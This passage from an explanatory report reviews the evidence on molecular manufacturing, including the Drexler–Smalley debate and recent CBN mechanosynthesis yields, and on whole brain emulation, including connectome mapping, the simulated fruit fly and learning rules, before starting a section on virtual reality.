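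Smalley had two objections to molecular assemblers. He thought an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. He also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off where the builder wants it. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which quotes the line, points out that both objections are about mechanosynthesis, not self-replication.

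Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler opened by calling Smalley's objection about fingers a straw man. He had always proposed to position reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction and so don't need separate fingers to hold them. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins, also work without fingers.

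Smalley replied that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and then they can't make silicon, steel or anything else that water chemistry can't produce. If they work without water, he argued, they need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis requires water was poor. As Drexler replied, chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, for example by depositing them from a vapour. In a letter the following year, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse his claim about water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reproduces the letter.

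Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He accepted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on his experience as a chemist, and neither could point to an experiment on the kind of reaction they were arguing about.

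### What the reviewers made of it

Congress asked for a feasibility study in 2003, and a National Research Council committee reported its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it would not rely on them. It thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of the kind of factory he proposed. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which was later achieved, and to then-current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

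The committee pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not how to build it, particularly when the tools for building it are themselves structures that nobody can make yet. This limitation applies to most designs of this type.

The committee also made a rough extrapolation from the chip industry. If manufacturers kept halving the smallest feature on a chip every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. The arithmetic is correct, since eight halvings reduce 90 nanometres to 0.35, but the extrapolation only describes how finely a factory can draw patterns on a surface. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

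Richard Jones, a physicist then at Sheffield, objected to Drexler's designs, which use rigid parts like gears and bearings. He argued in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) that the physics is different at the nanoscale, where water behaves like thick syrup, random collisions never stop and surfaces stick to each other. Cells use soft molecules that change shape, and they exploit the collisions to move things around. Drexler regarded biology's soft materials as a handicap that engineers could avoid, but Jones thought they suited the conditions.

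*Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on Jones's blog, Soft Machines, turned his doubts into a list of research problems: the stability of small diamond parts, thermal motion, friction, a workable motor, a way to get raw materials into a sealed interior without letting in stray molecules, and a path from existing technology to the finished factory. In a later interview, Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones saw some progress on the first three, thanks to a program for designing molecular parts, but that progress had stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor or the raw materials.

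Some of these problems look more manageable than others. Jones pointed out that the outer carbon atoms of a very small diamond sphere rearrange themselves into graphite. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* notes that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice capped with hydrogen atoms, melts at 270°C without turning into graphite. So the problem is serious for bare surfaces but much less so for capped ones. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the two theorists who have worked longest on diamond mechanosynthesis, called several of Jones's points "research challenges, not showstoppers".

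Open Philanthropy spoke mainly to five people, among them Drexler and Jones. It found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most interviewees found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible, but Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Open Philanthropy also found that the relevant pages of a dismissive Royal Society report cited only the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper and one chemist's opinion.

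Drexler and Jones disagreed about why progress was so slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement on whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it. Jones thought the science was just very hard.

The early experiments fitted Jones's explanation. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration had published computer studies of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for building diamond, and from 2008 Moriarty's group had about $3 million to test some of them. Diamond was extremely difficult to image and prepare, and the group moved to silicon after about a year. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 survey of the field, found that research on diamond mechanosynthesis had stalled.

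### An upside-down microscope

The new results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. Researchers have pushed atoms around with these microscopes since about 1990. But the tip is a bad chemical tool, because they rarely know how its last few atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

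Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, swapped the roles of the microscope's tip and the surface opposite it. The moving part is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C blunts the top into a clean, flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres across, which is the build site. The surface opposite carries sparsely scattered tall molecules that serve as the sharp tips. Each molecule has three legs that attach to the surface, a rigid cage, and a head made of two carbon atoms, capped with a protective iodine atom.

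When the pyramid passes over one of these molecules, the molecule produces an image of the terrace. The molecule can then react with the terrace. Afterwards, the team moves the pyramid to a fresh molecule and images the same spot on the terrace again to see what changed. Molecules of the right type are chemically identical, but some land in the wrong position, so the team has to pick out good ones from their images.

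To remove a hydrogen atom from the terrace, the team first covers the silicon with hydrogen. It then raises the voltage over one molecule until the iodine cap comes off, which leaves the two carbon atoms highly reactive. It lines the molecule up with the chosen hydrogen atom, sets the voltage to zero and moves the terrace closer. If nothing happens, it tries again 0.05 nanometres closer. At larger distances, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen in place. That is thousands of times the thermal energy available at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks to nothing and the hydrogen moves across to the carbon. No current flows during the reaction, so the mechanical movement alone causes it.

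Others had removed single hydrogen atoms from silicon long before, by hitting them with electrons. Barrera and colleagues added a method that removes them by contact with a known molecule, and it worked in 27 of 28 trials.

### Adding carbon

Building requires adding atoms, and Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, added two carbon atoms to a silicon surface at 4 kelvin. They first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the terrace with voltage pulses, which exposed two reactive silicon atoms on either side of a trough. Then, again at zero voltage, they brought up a molecule without its iodine cap, and the outer atom of its two-carbon unit bonded to one of the silicon atoms. When they pulled the terrace back, the bond between the unit and the molecule's cage broke, and the unit folded down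 across the trough and bonded to the second silicon atom.

Smalley's sticky-finger problem applies when the team pulls the tool back, because the carbon is bonded to both the tool and the silicon and could stay with the tool. The two bonds have almost equal calculated strengths, 5.20 electronvolts on the tool's side and 5.14 on the silicon side, so the silicon bond should break first. In practice, the tool's bond nearly always broke first. The calculation uses small stand-in molecules, so it can't predict the outcome when the gap is that narrow.

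The team could also place a unit next to an earlier one, or add a second unit on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The table gives the results for a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Operation | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
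| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a failure. In the most common identified failure, which occurred in nine of the 351 attempts, the tool removed a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon. The largest pattern was an X of nine separate units, or 18 carbon atoms, and the longest chain had four. The structures stayed intact for days or weeks at 4 kelvin. The team identified them by comparing images with simulations and by checking how each tool's own imaging changed after the reaction, which is good but indirect evidence.

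### Removing silicon

The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. It could also pull a silicon atom out of the surface. Because the results were so mixed, the team could rarely plan more than about five operations in a row.

The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom that joined the head to the cage with a carbon atom, which holds the head more firmly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms. In one case, an operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, and the researchers saw it and removed it with another tool, which is a simple kind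 of error correction.

### What this settles

Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together will mostly produce the wrong reaction is false for these reactions. Across the four operations in the table, Cowie and colleagues got the intended product 327 times out of 351, in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. The tool released its carbon where they wanted it to. These results show that the problems of fat and sticky fingers are not universal.

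He was also partly right that chemists need to guide a reaction, and that simply bringing two objects together is too crude. The results on bare silicon support this. Researchers controlled the reactions by preparing the two reactive sites beforehand and redesigning the tool's bonds, so making the mechanical step reliable took a great deal of ordinary chemistry. The list of reactions still has only four entries: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, attaching a two-carbon unit to silicon, and attaching one such unit to another. Nobody can tell from these whether the full list will have forty entries or four thousand, or whether it will include the reactions needed to build a diamond gear.

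All three papers come from the same company, CBN Nano Technologies. The company, its parent the Canadian Bank Note Company, and the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund paid for the work. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers. Blue and colleagues declare that the company has filed patents and wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, and that their underlying data are not public because they are part of its intellectual property. The papers report their failures in detail, which makes them more credible, but replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence.

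Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from June 2026, is fairly careful about the results, although Biostasis is a cryonics site and might have reason to oversell them, since reviving frozen bodies would need something like medical nanobots. It says that the experiments support Drexler on his central point, but that they amount to neither an assembler nor a medical nanorobot, and that the distance to repairing a human brain "remains enormous". It also lists independent replication as an open question.

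The results also bear on why the field moved so slowly. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year up to 2007 and $0.8 million a year for the next three years. The first CBN paper, by contrast, has 60 authors. Progress came when a company put a large team on the problem for years, which suggests that Drexler was right that neglect was part of the reason. But Jones has a point too, because the team avoided diamond, the material the earlier attempt had failed with.

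### From 93% to a machine

A 93% yield is excellent in chemistry but far too low for a factory that must complete many operations in a row. If each operation succeeds 93% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of completing n operations in a row is 0.93^n, which is 48% for 10 operations and 0.07% for 100. To have an even chance of completing a million operations, a builder needs a failure rate of about 7 in 10 million per operation.

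A medical nanorobot would require a still lower failure rate. The Nanofactory Collaboration says one might contain many billions of atoms in millions of basic parts. If each atom takes one operation, a 50% chance of placing a billion atoms without a failure requires a failure rate of about 7 per 10 billion operations.

The perfect scores for removing silicon don't show that such low failure rates are achievable. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7 in 10 million, the team would have to complete more than four million operations without a failure.

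Manufacturers correct their failures, and the National Research Council committee pointed to sorting and purification as the usual methods. A builder could make small parts and throw away the bad ones. If 7% of operations fail, about half of the parts that take 10 operations come out right, which is tolerable, but only about one in 1,400 of those that take 100 operations does. The alternative is repair, and CBN's microscope is well suited to it because the team looks at the site after each operation. To reduce the failure rate from 7% to 7 in 10 million, inspection and repair would have to catch and fix all but one failure in 100,000. Some failures may also be impossible to undo.

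Inspection takes time, which is the other problem. A billion operations would take almost 32 years at one per second, but 17 minutes at Drexler's target of a million per second. CBN's researchers take a new image after each small step towards the surface, and they have to move to a new molecule after each reaction because the old one is used up. Thorough inspection will limit speed at least until somebody finds a much quicker way to do it.

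### The route through proteins and DNA

Drexler has long favoured a different start. In his 2003 letters he suggested using self-assembly to make molecular machines that work in solution. These machines would give limited control over where reactions happen, which could then be used to build more capable systems. Open Philanthropy reports that Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT, also preferred this "soft" route. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about microscopes.

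In self-assembly, random collisions bring molecules into contact, and their shapes determine how they fit together. Cells rely heavily on this process. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, and under the right conditions these pieces assemble themselves in a test tube.

DNA origami uses the same principle to make shapes that people choose. Each of the four bases in DNA binds to one particular partner, so a designer can decide which stretches of DNA will stick together. Researchers usually mix one long strand with many short ones. As the mixture cools, each short strand binds to two or more separate stretches of the long strand and draws them together, which folds the long strand into the planned shape. The great advantage over CBN, which builds one structure at a time, is that a single test tube produces enormous numbers of copies at once.

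Proteins are harder to design than DNA but can do more, since they speed up reactions, recognise other molecules and generate motion. By 2006 researchers had attached part of a natural rotary motor to an artificial structure and modified it so that adding zinc stopped the rotation and removing zinc restarted it. AI programs have since made it much easier to design proteins from scratch.

Self-assembly has its own reliability problem, because random motion sets a minimum error rate at any given temperature. Lowering the temperature reduces the errors but soon makes assembly unacceptably slow. The National Research Council committee therefore expected yields to become negligible beyond some level of complexity, unless the process includes a way to correct errors. Cells have mechanisms for this, and designers can copy some of them.

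It is also unclear whether the soft route leads to Drexler's factory. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones. Protein machines fall far short of diamond ones in stiffness, speed and heat tolerance, which the computers and production rates in *Nanosystems* depend on. These limits may matter less in medicine, because soft machines already work in warm salty water, where a nanobot would have to operate. The first useful robots in the bloodstream may look more like modified cells or viruses than like Kurzweil's machines.

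### The distance to a nanobot in the brain

Nanobots would be one of the products of Drexler's factory, not components of it, so anyone who wants rigid nanobots has to build the factory first and then design the robot. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four capabilities that the factory requires: mechanosynthesis with diamond, assembly of finished parts into machines, millions of assembly lines running in parallel, and software to design all this. The CBN experiments make a start on the first, using silicon rather than diamond.

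- **Solid parts.** CBN's carbon lies on a silicon surface in short chains. A gear or a bearing needs a rigid three-dimensional block with the right surface, and then it has to come off the silicon.
- **Tools that reload.** Each CBN molecule works once. A factory needs tools that pick up new material and go back to work, and the reloading has to be as reliable as the building.
- **Copies.** One robot is no use to a patient. Kurzweil's plan calls for billions of them in a single brain, and the factory has to make its own assembly lines before it can produce anything in such numbers.
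- **A complete machine.** The robot needs power, sensors, a computer, a way to move and a way to communicate, all within the size of a blood cell. It must also get rid of its waste heat.
- **Survival in the body.** The robot has to work among proteins that stick to its surface and immune cells that attack foreign objects, and doctors need a way to remove it or switch it off.

The cold and the vacuum are less of an obstacle than they seem. As Biostasis points out, chip factories also use vacuum chambers and extreme temperatures, and the finished chips work well on a desk. But a finished robot would have to work at body temperature, where its parts wobble about nine times as much as they would at 4 kelvin, and in a liquid whose molecules constantly collide with it. Jones's objections about collisions and sticky surfaces are most serious under these conditions, and the CBN experiments don't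 address them.

Much of the medical side is also untested. The Nanofactory Collaboration says that theorists have done only preliminary analyses of such robots' basic capabilities and biocompatibility. Researchers could study part of the problem now by putting diamond particles of the right size into animals and tracking what happens. They would have to build working machines before they could find out how a brain responds to billions of them in its capillaries.

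## Can a human brain be scanned and run as software?

Kurzweil wanted nanobots in the brain partly to map it from the inside. Researchers today map brains by examining dead tissue under microscopes, so they don't need molecular manufacturing. Whole brain emulation could therefore succeed without nanobots.

To run a brain as software, researchers have to map every neuron and every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. A complete map is called a connectome. They also have to learn the rules for how neurons turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, and how experience changes neurons and synapses. Finally, they have to run the map and the rules together on a computer, preferably with a simulated body that provides sensory input and carries out movements.

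### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

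*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later web edition by the same team, requires an emulation to include, at minimum, nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types. The emulated neurons must also work on the timescale of real spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. This standard does not include learning. Max Schons, who led the project, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must also include hormones, some cells that are not neurons, and the way activity changes the wiring. No existing model has all of these features.

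The team took its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the roadmap covered scanning, turning scans into working models, and the computers to run them. The 2025 report gives much more weight to recording the activity of living brains. Anatomy alone leaves many of a model's settings unknown, and recordings are the main way to determine them and check the result.

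Much has improved since 2008. Researchers can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the overall data rate of such recordings has risen about a hundredfold. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. But no one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

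### Scanning dead brains and living ones

Researchers now map brains much as Bostrom described. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the sections with electron microscopes. Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people check the tracing because the software sometimes splits a neuron in two or joins it to its neighbour. The process destroys the brain and records it at a single moment.

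Kurzweil's nanobots would scan a living brain from its capillaries. Even if someone could build them, they would have trouble seeing anything useful. A robot in a capillary would be many micrometres from most of the synapses it had to scan, and the finest parts of a neuron are only tens of nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, and electron microscopes need a vacuum. The robots would probably have to leave the capillaries and squeeze between the cells. If they could do that safely, they would have a great advantage over a microscope because they could examine the same synapse again a week later.

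The size of the job with today's method is easy to work out. To trace neurons reliably, a microscope needs about one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) every 10 nanometres. A cubic millimetre then contains 10^15 voxels, and a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17. A fast electron microscope records up to 200 million voxels a second, so it would need about 80 years for one mouse brain. Twenty of them would need four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume:

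80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

A laboratory would need 19,000 microscopes running day and night to image a whole human brain in ten years. At one byte per voxel, the images would take up about 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes.

Checking the tracing costs even more than taking the pictures. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a study of what a mouse connectome would take, estimates that manual proofreading would require about 100,000 person-years. Adapting Wellcome's figures, E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, estimates $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The proofreading estimates may be too low. Schons says that one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread, and at that rate a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 1.5 million person-years.

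Three newer methods have made Schons much more optimistic. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twentyfold, so synapses become visible under cheaper light microscopes. Dyes can then show which proteins are present, which electron microscopes mostly can't. E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so software can tell neighbours apart by colour. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years would fall to 1,250.

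With these methods, Schons thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The largest piece mapped in this detail so far is about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and that map still needs more proofreading. The estimate therefore depends on the methods working together at a scale they have not yet reached.

### What researchers have managed so far

The table draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues, with results from 2026 added.

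| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half the neurons | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, with proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Circuits for eye movements and swimming |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Brain and nerve cord in a simulated body |
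| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Very small regions | The full number of neurons, with estimated wiring |

Sceptics often point out that researchers have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still can't reproduce its full behaviour. The best model, BAAIWorm, makes a simulated worm zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces little other behaviour.

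The worm is hard to record because it bends and twists as it crawls, and its wiring only partly predicts how its signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took paths that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. No simulation of the worm yet includes its neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. These findings suggest that a connectome is far from enough to simulate a brain, at least in an animal that relies so heavily on chemical signals.

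### A fly that runs on its wiring

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024, a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of the whole fly brain and got the right feeding response, though most of the model's neurons stayed inactive. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a similar model walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this simulated fly can't form a memory, and the technology site The Verge disputed in a headline that a fly had been uploaded to a computer.

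Brain maps have improved too. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and others published a map of a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons.

The most informative test came a month later, from Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 172,433 very simple model neurons. They took the neurons' settings from an earlier model and did not train the network. Then they put it in a simulated body and had it search for odour sources among obstacles.

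The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. The specific wiring therefore determines a good deal of the simulated fly's behaviour, as long as the fly can sense the results of its own movements.

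Some of the behaviour came from outside the connectome, however. The researchers wrote the rules that turn odours into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps, so the network steers the legs but does not generate the walking movements. They also tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, using criteria set in advance. Seven passed outright, four failed and four worked only partly or under special conditions. For example, the connectome records only chemical synapses, so the signal for an escape jump did not reach the jump muscle's neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand.

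Smell caused a larger problem. An odour activates 5 to 10% of the neurons that store memories of smells in a real fly, but it activated 68% of them in the model until the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Software had also wrongly guessed one neuron's chemical transmitter from the images, so in the model that neuron excited the memory neurons instead of inhibiting them.

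These results bear on the old disagreement between Bostrom and Kurzweil over whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it. Copying worked surprisingly well for the fly, which supports Bostrom's view that it can be done. But in Kurzweil's favor, the researchers could find and repair the faults only because biologists already knew how those circuits behave in a living fly. In a part of the human brain that nobody understands well, a similar fault might go unnoticed.

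### From fish to people

The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch activity across most of its brain. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to various tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. It matches the wiring of one animal to that animal's brain activity, which researchers need to learn how one predicts the other.

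Scientists have scanned a single cubic millimetre of mouse brain. According to Lab Manager, they recorded activity in part of a mouse's visual cortex while it watched films and YouTube clips, then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Proofreaders have finished checking only a small fraction of the neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, they have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

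Existing models of the entire human brain have the right number of neurons but not the right connections. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120th of real speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was about a million times too coarse to show individual cells. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, again with wiring derived from MRI.

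Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in their web edition that a human brain made of simple neurons needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations per second. That speed is a thousand times Kurzweil's figure for a functional equivalent of the brain, but Schons puts it at about 20,000 modern GPUs, and AI companies already run larger clusters. Moving data between chips is harder than doing the arithmetic. The CerebroSim run used only about 1% of its machines' peak arithmetic speed.

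CerebroSim saves memory by recalculating synapses from a fixed recipe whenever a signal arrives, instead of storing them all. The recipe produces the same result every time, so the model can't keep changes in a synapse's strength and therefore can't learn.

### Why learning may be the hardest part

The brain stores lasting memories largely by changing its synapses. If a brain model's synapses are fixed, an event can alter its pattern of firing for a while, but no trace of the event remains once that activity dies away. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember a conversation the next day.

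Real synapses change on several timescales. Some changes in strength last less than a second, and others last hours or much longer. Over days and weeks, the brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins it makes, and researchers understand them less well.

A scan shows how strong a synapse was when the animal died, but not the rule by which its strength changed. To learn the rule, researchers would have to see the same synapse before and after a change and know which signals it received in between. The methods that show every synapse in detail work only on dead tissue, while those that work in living animals follow relatively few synapses at a time. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

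More money would buy more microscopes and chips, but it is less clear what spending would help find the rules for learning. This is the best reason to think learning is the hardest gap to close. Testing the rules would also be slow. If a model's neurons fire wrongly, its behaviour will probably go wrong at once, but a slightly wrong learning rule might take months of simulated life to noticeably change its personality.

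Minnick and colleagues gave a simulated fly a rule by which dopamine, a chemical that signals reward or punishment, weakens certain synapses. After training, the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached. The rule covers only one well-studied circuit, and the learning was specific to the trained odour only after the researchers had corrected the strength of those smell synapses. But the result is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that a connectome model can learn when researchers know the rule. The rules may also be much the same across people, in which case researchers would have to discover them only once.

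### A forecast that failed

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to build detailed computer models of brain tissue. In a 2009 TED talk, he said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013, the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

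In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a detailed model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The team inferred most of the connections from samples, using general rules, rather than tracing them. By then, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the aims and management of the Human Brain Project, which Markram led. After a review, he lost control of the project, and it shifted towards shared data and computing tools. It ended in 2023 and the Blue Brain Project ended in 2024, neither having emulated any mammal's brain.

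If Markram's forecast meant only a model with as many neurons as a human brain, the Fudan group built one in 2024, five years late. Nobody is close to building a model that works like a human brain, if that is what he meant. He had enough computing power to build large models but lacked the measurements to make them accurate, the same shortage that the 2025 report describes. His failure shows that a large budget and a supercomputer can't make up for missing data, but it is weak evidence about whether emulation is possible in the long run.

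### Could emulation come before AGI?

Current forecasts are more cautious than Markram's. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute where one of the 2025 report's authors works, says emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. Another author, Philip Shiu, holds shares in Eon Systems, so he has a financial interest in such forecasts.

If one of these small emulations succeeds, Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could be up to ten times as high, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which could push human emulation to the 2090s. The human cost estimate seems to depend on equipment getting much cheaper, since Schons puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion at current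 prices. Sandberg's median date for human emulation is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

Schons's dates are for a generic human emulation. Schons expects researchers to build the first one by combining data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Uploading a particular person, as Moravec described, would have to come later.

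Emulation is therefore unlikely to be the first form of AGI. Even if human-level AI arrived fifteen years after Kurzweil's date of 2029, it would still come before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Emulation matters more as a fallback in case AI stalls, because the two have different bottlenecks. If AI companies reached a limit on what they can achieve with more data and chips, researchers could still slice and scan brains.

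Partial success with emulation could still teach engineers how to build brain-inspired AI, as Bostrom expected. The Allen Institute hopes that emulations will help AI learn more efficiently and use less energy. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model trained this way might be a good simulation of the brain without being an emulation.

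So far, though, most of the help has gone from AI to brain mapping. The leading AI systems use a rough idea of the neuron that is much older than any connectome, and their designs take almost nothing from detailed brain maps. Brain mappers now rely on AI to trace neurons, and the fly connectomes would have taken far longer without it.

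## Is immersive virtual reality a step towards superintelligence?

Virtual reality (VR) replaces what a person sees and hears with a computer-generated scene that responds to their movements. People currently enter it by wearing a headset with a display in front of each eye. Full-immersion virtual reality would convince the other senses as well. Neither kind is a route to superintelligence on any of the lists compared earlier, but VR could still play one of four roles in the sequence:

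- a product of nanobots in the brain
- a home for uploaded minds, or for minds merged with machines
- a consumer market that pays for better interfaces between people and computers
- a training ground for AI

### Nanobots and uploads

In Kurzweil's scheme, the nanobots that supply virtual reality would also link brains to one another and add to human intelligence. He also expected "experience beaming", which would let one person share another's sensations. These are separate uses of the same machines, so people could gain the extra intelligence without using the virtual environments.

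The two uses would probably succeed or fail together, though. To make a virtual room convincing, nanobots would have to supply sensory signals that the brain accepts as real. Extending someone's reasoning would require something similar in parts of the brain whose signals researchers understand much less well, so nanobots that failed at VR would almost certainly fail at this too. Full-immersion VR would therefore be a useful early test of Kurzweil's merger of brains and machines, even though the merger doesn't depend on it.

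An uploaded mind needs a virtual world unless it has a robot body. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly found almost no odour sources with its senses switched off. A human emulation would need a much richer world, but simulating that world should take far less computation than running the brain. A fast gaming graphics card performs about 10^14 operations per second, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take 10^19. A world that needed ten such cards would add only 0.01% to the computation required.

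An upload doesn't need a headset either, because the software can send signals directly to the model's neurons. The hard part is knowing which signals to send. Even the fly model needed hand-written rules for smell, and a person's eyes, skin and gut would require far more. Better headsets would not help anyone discover those rules.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2019

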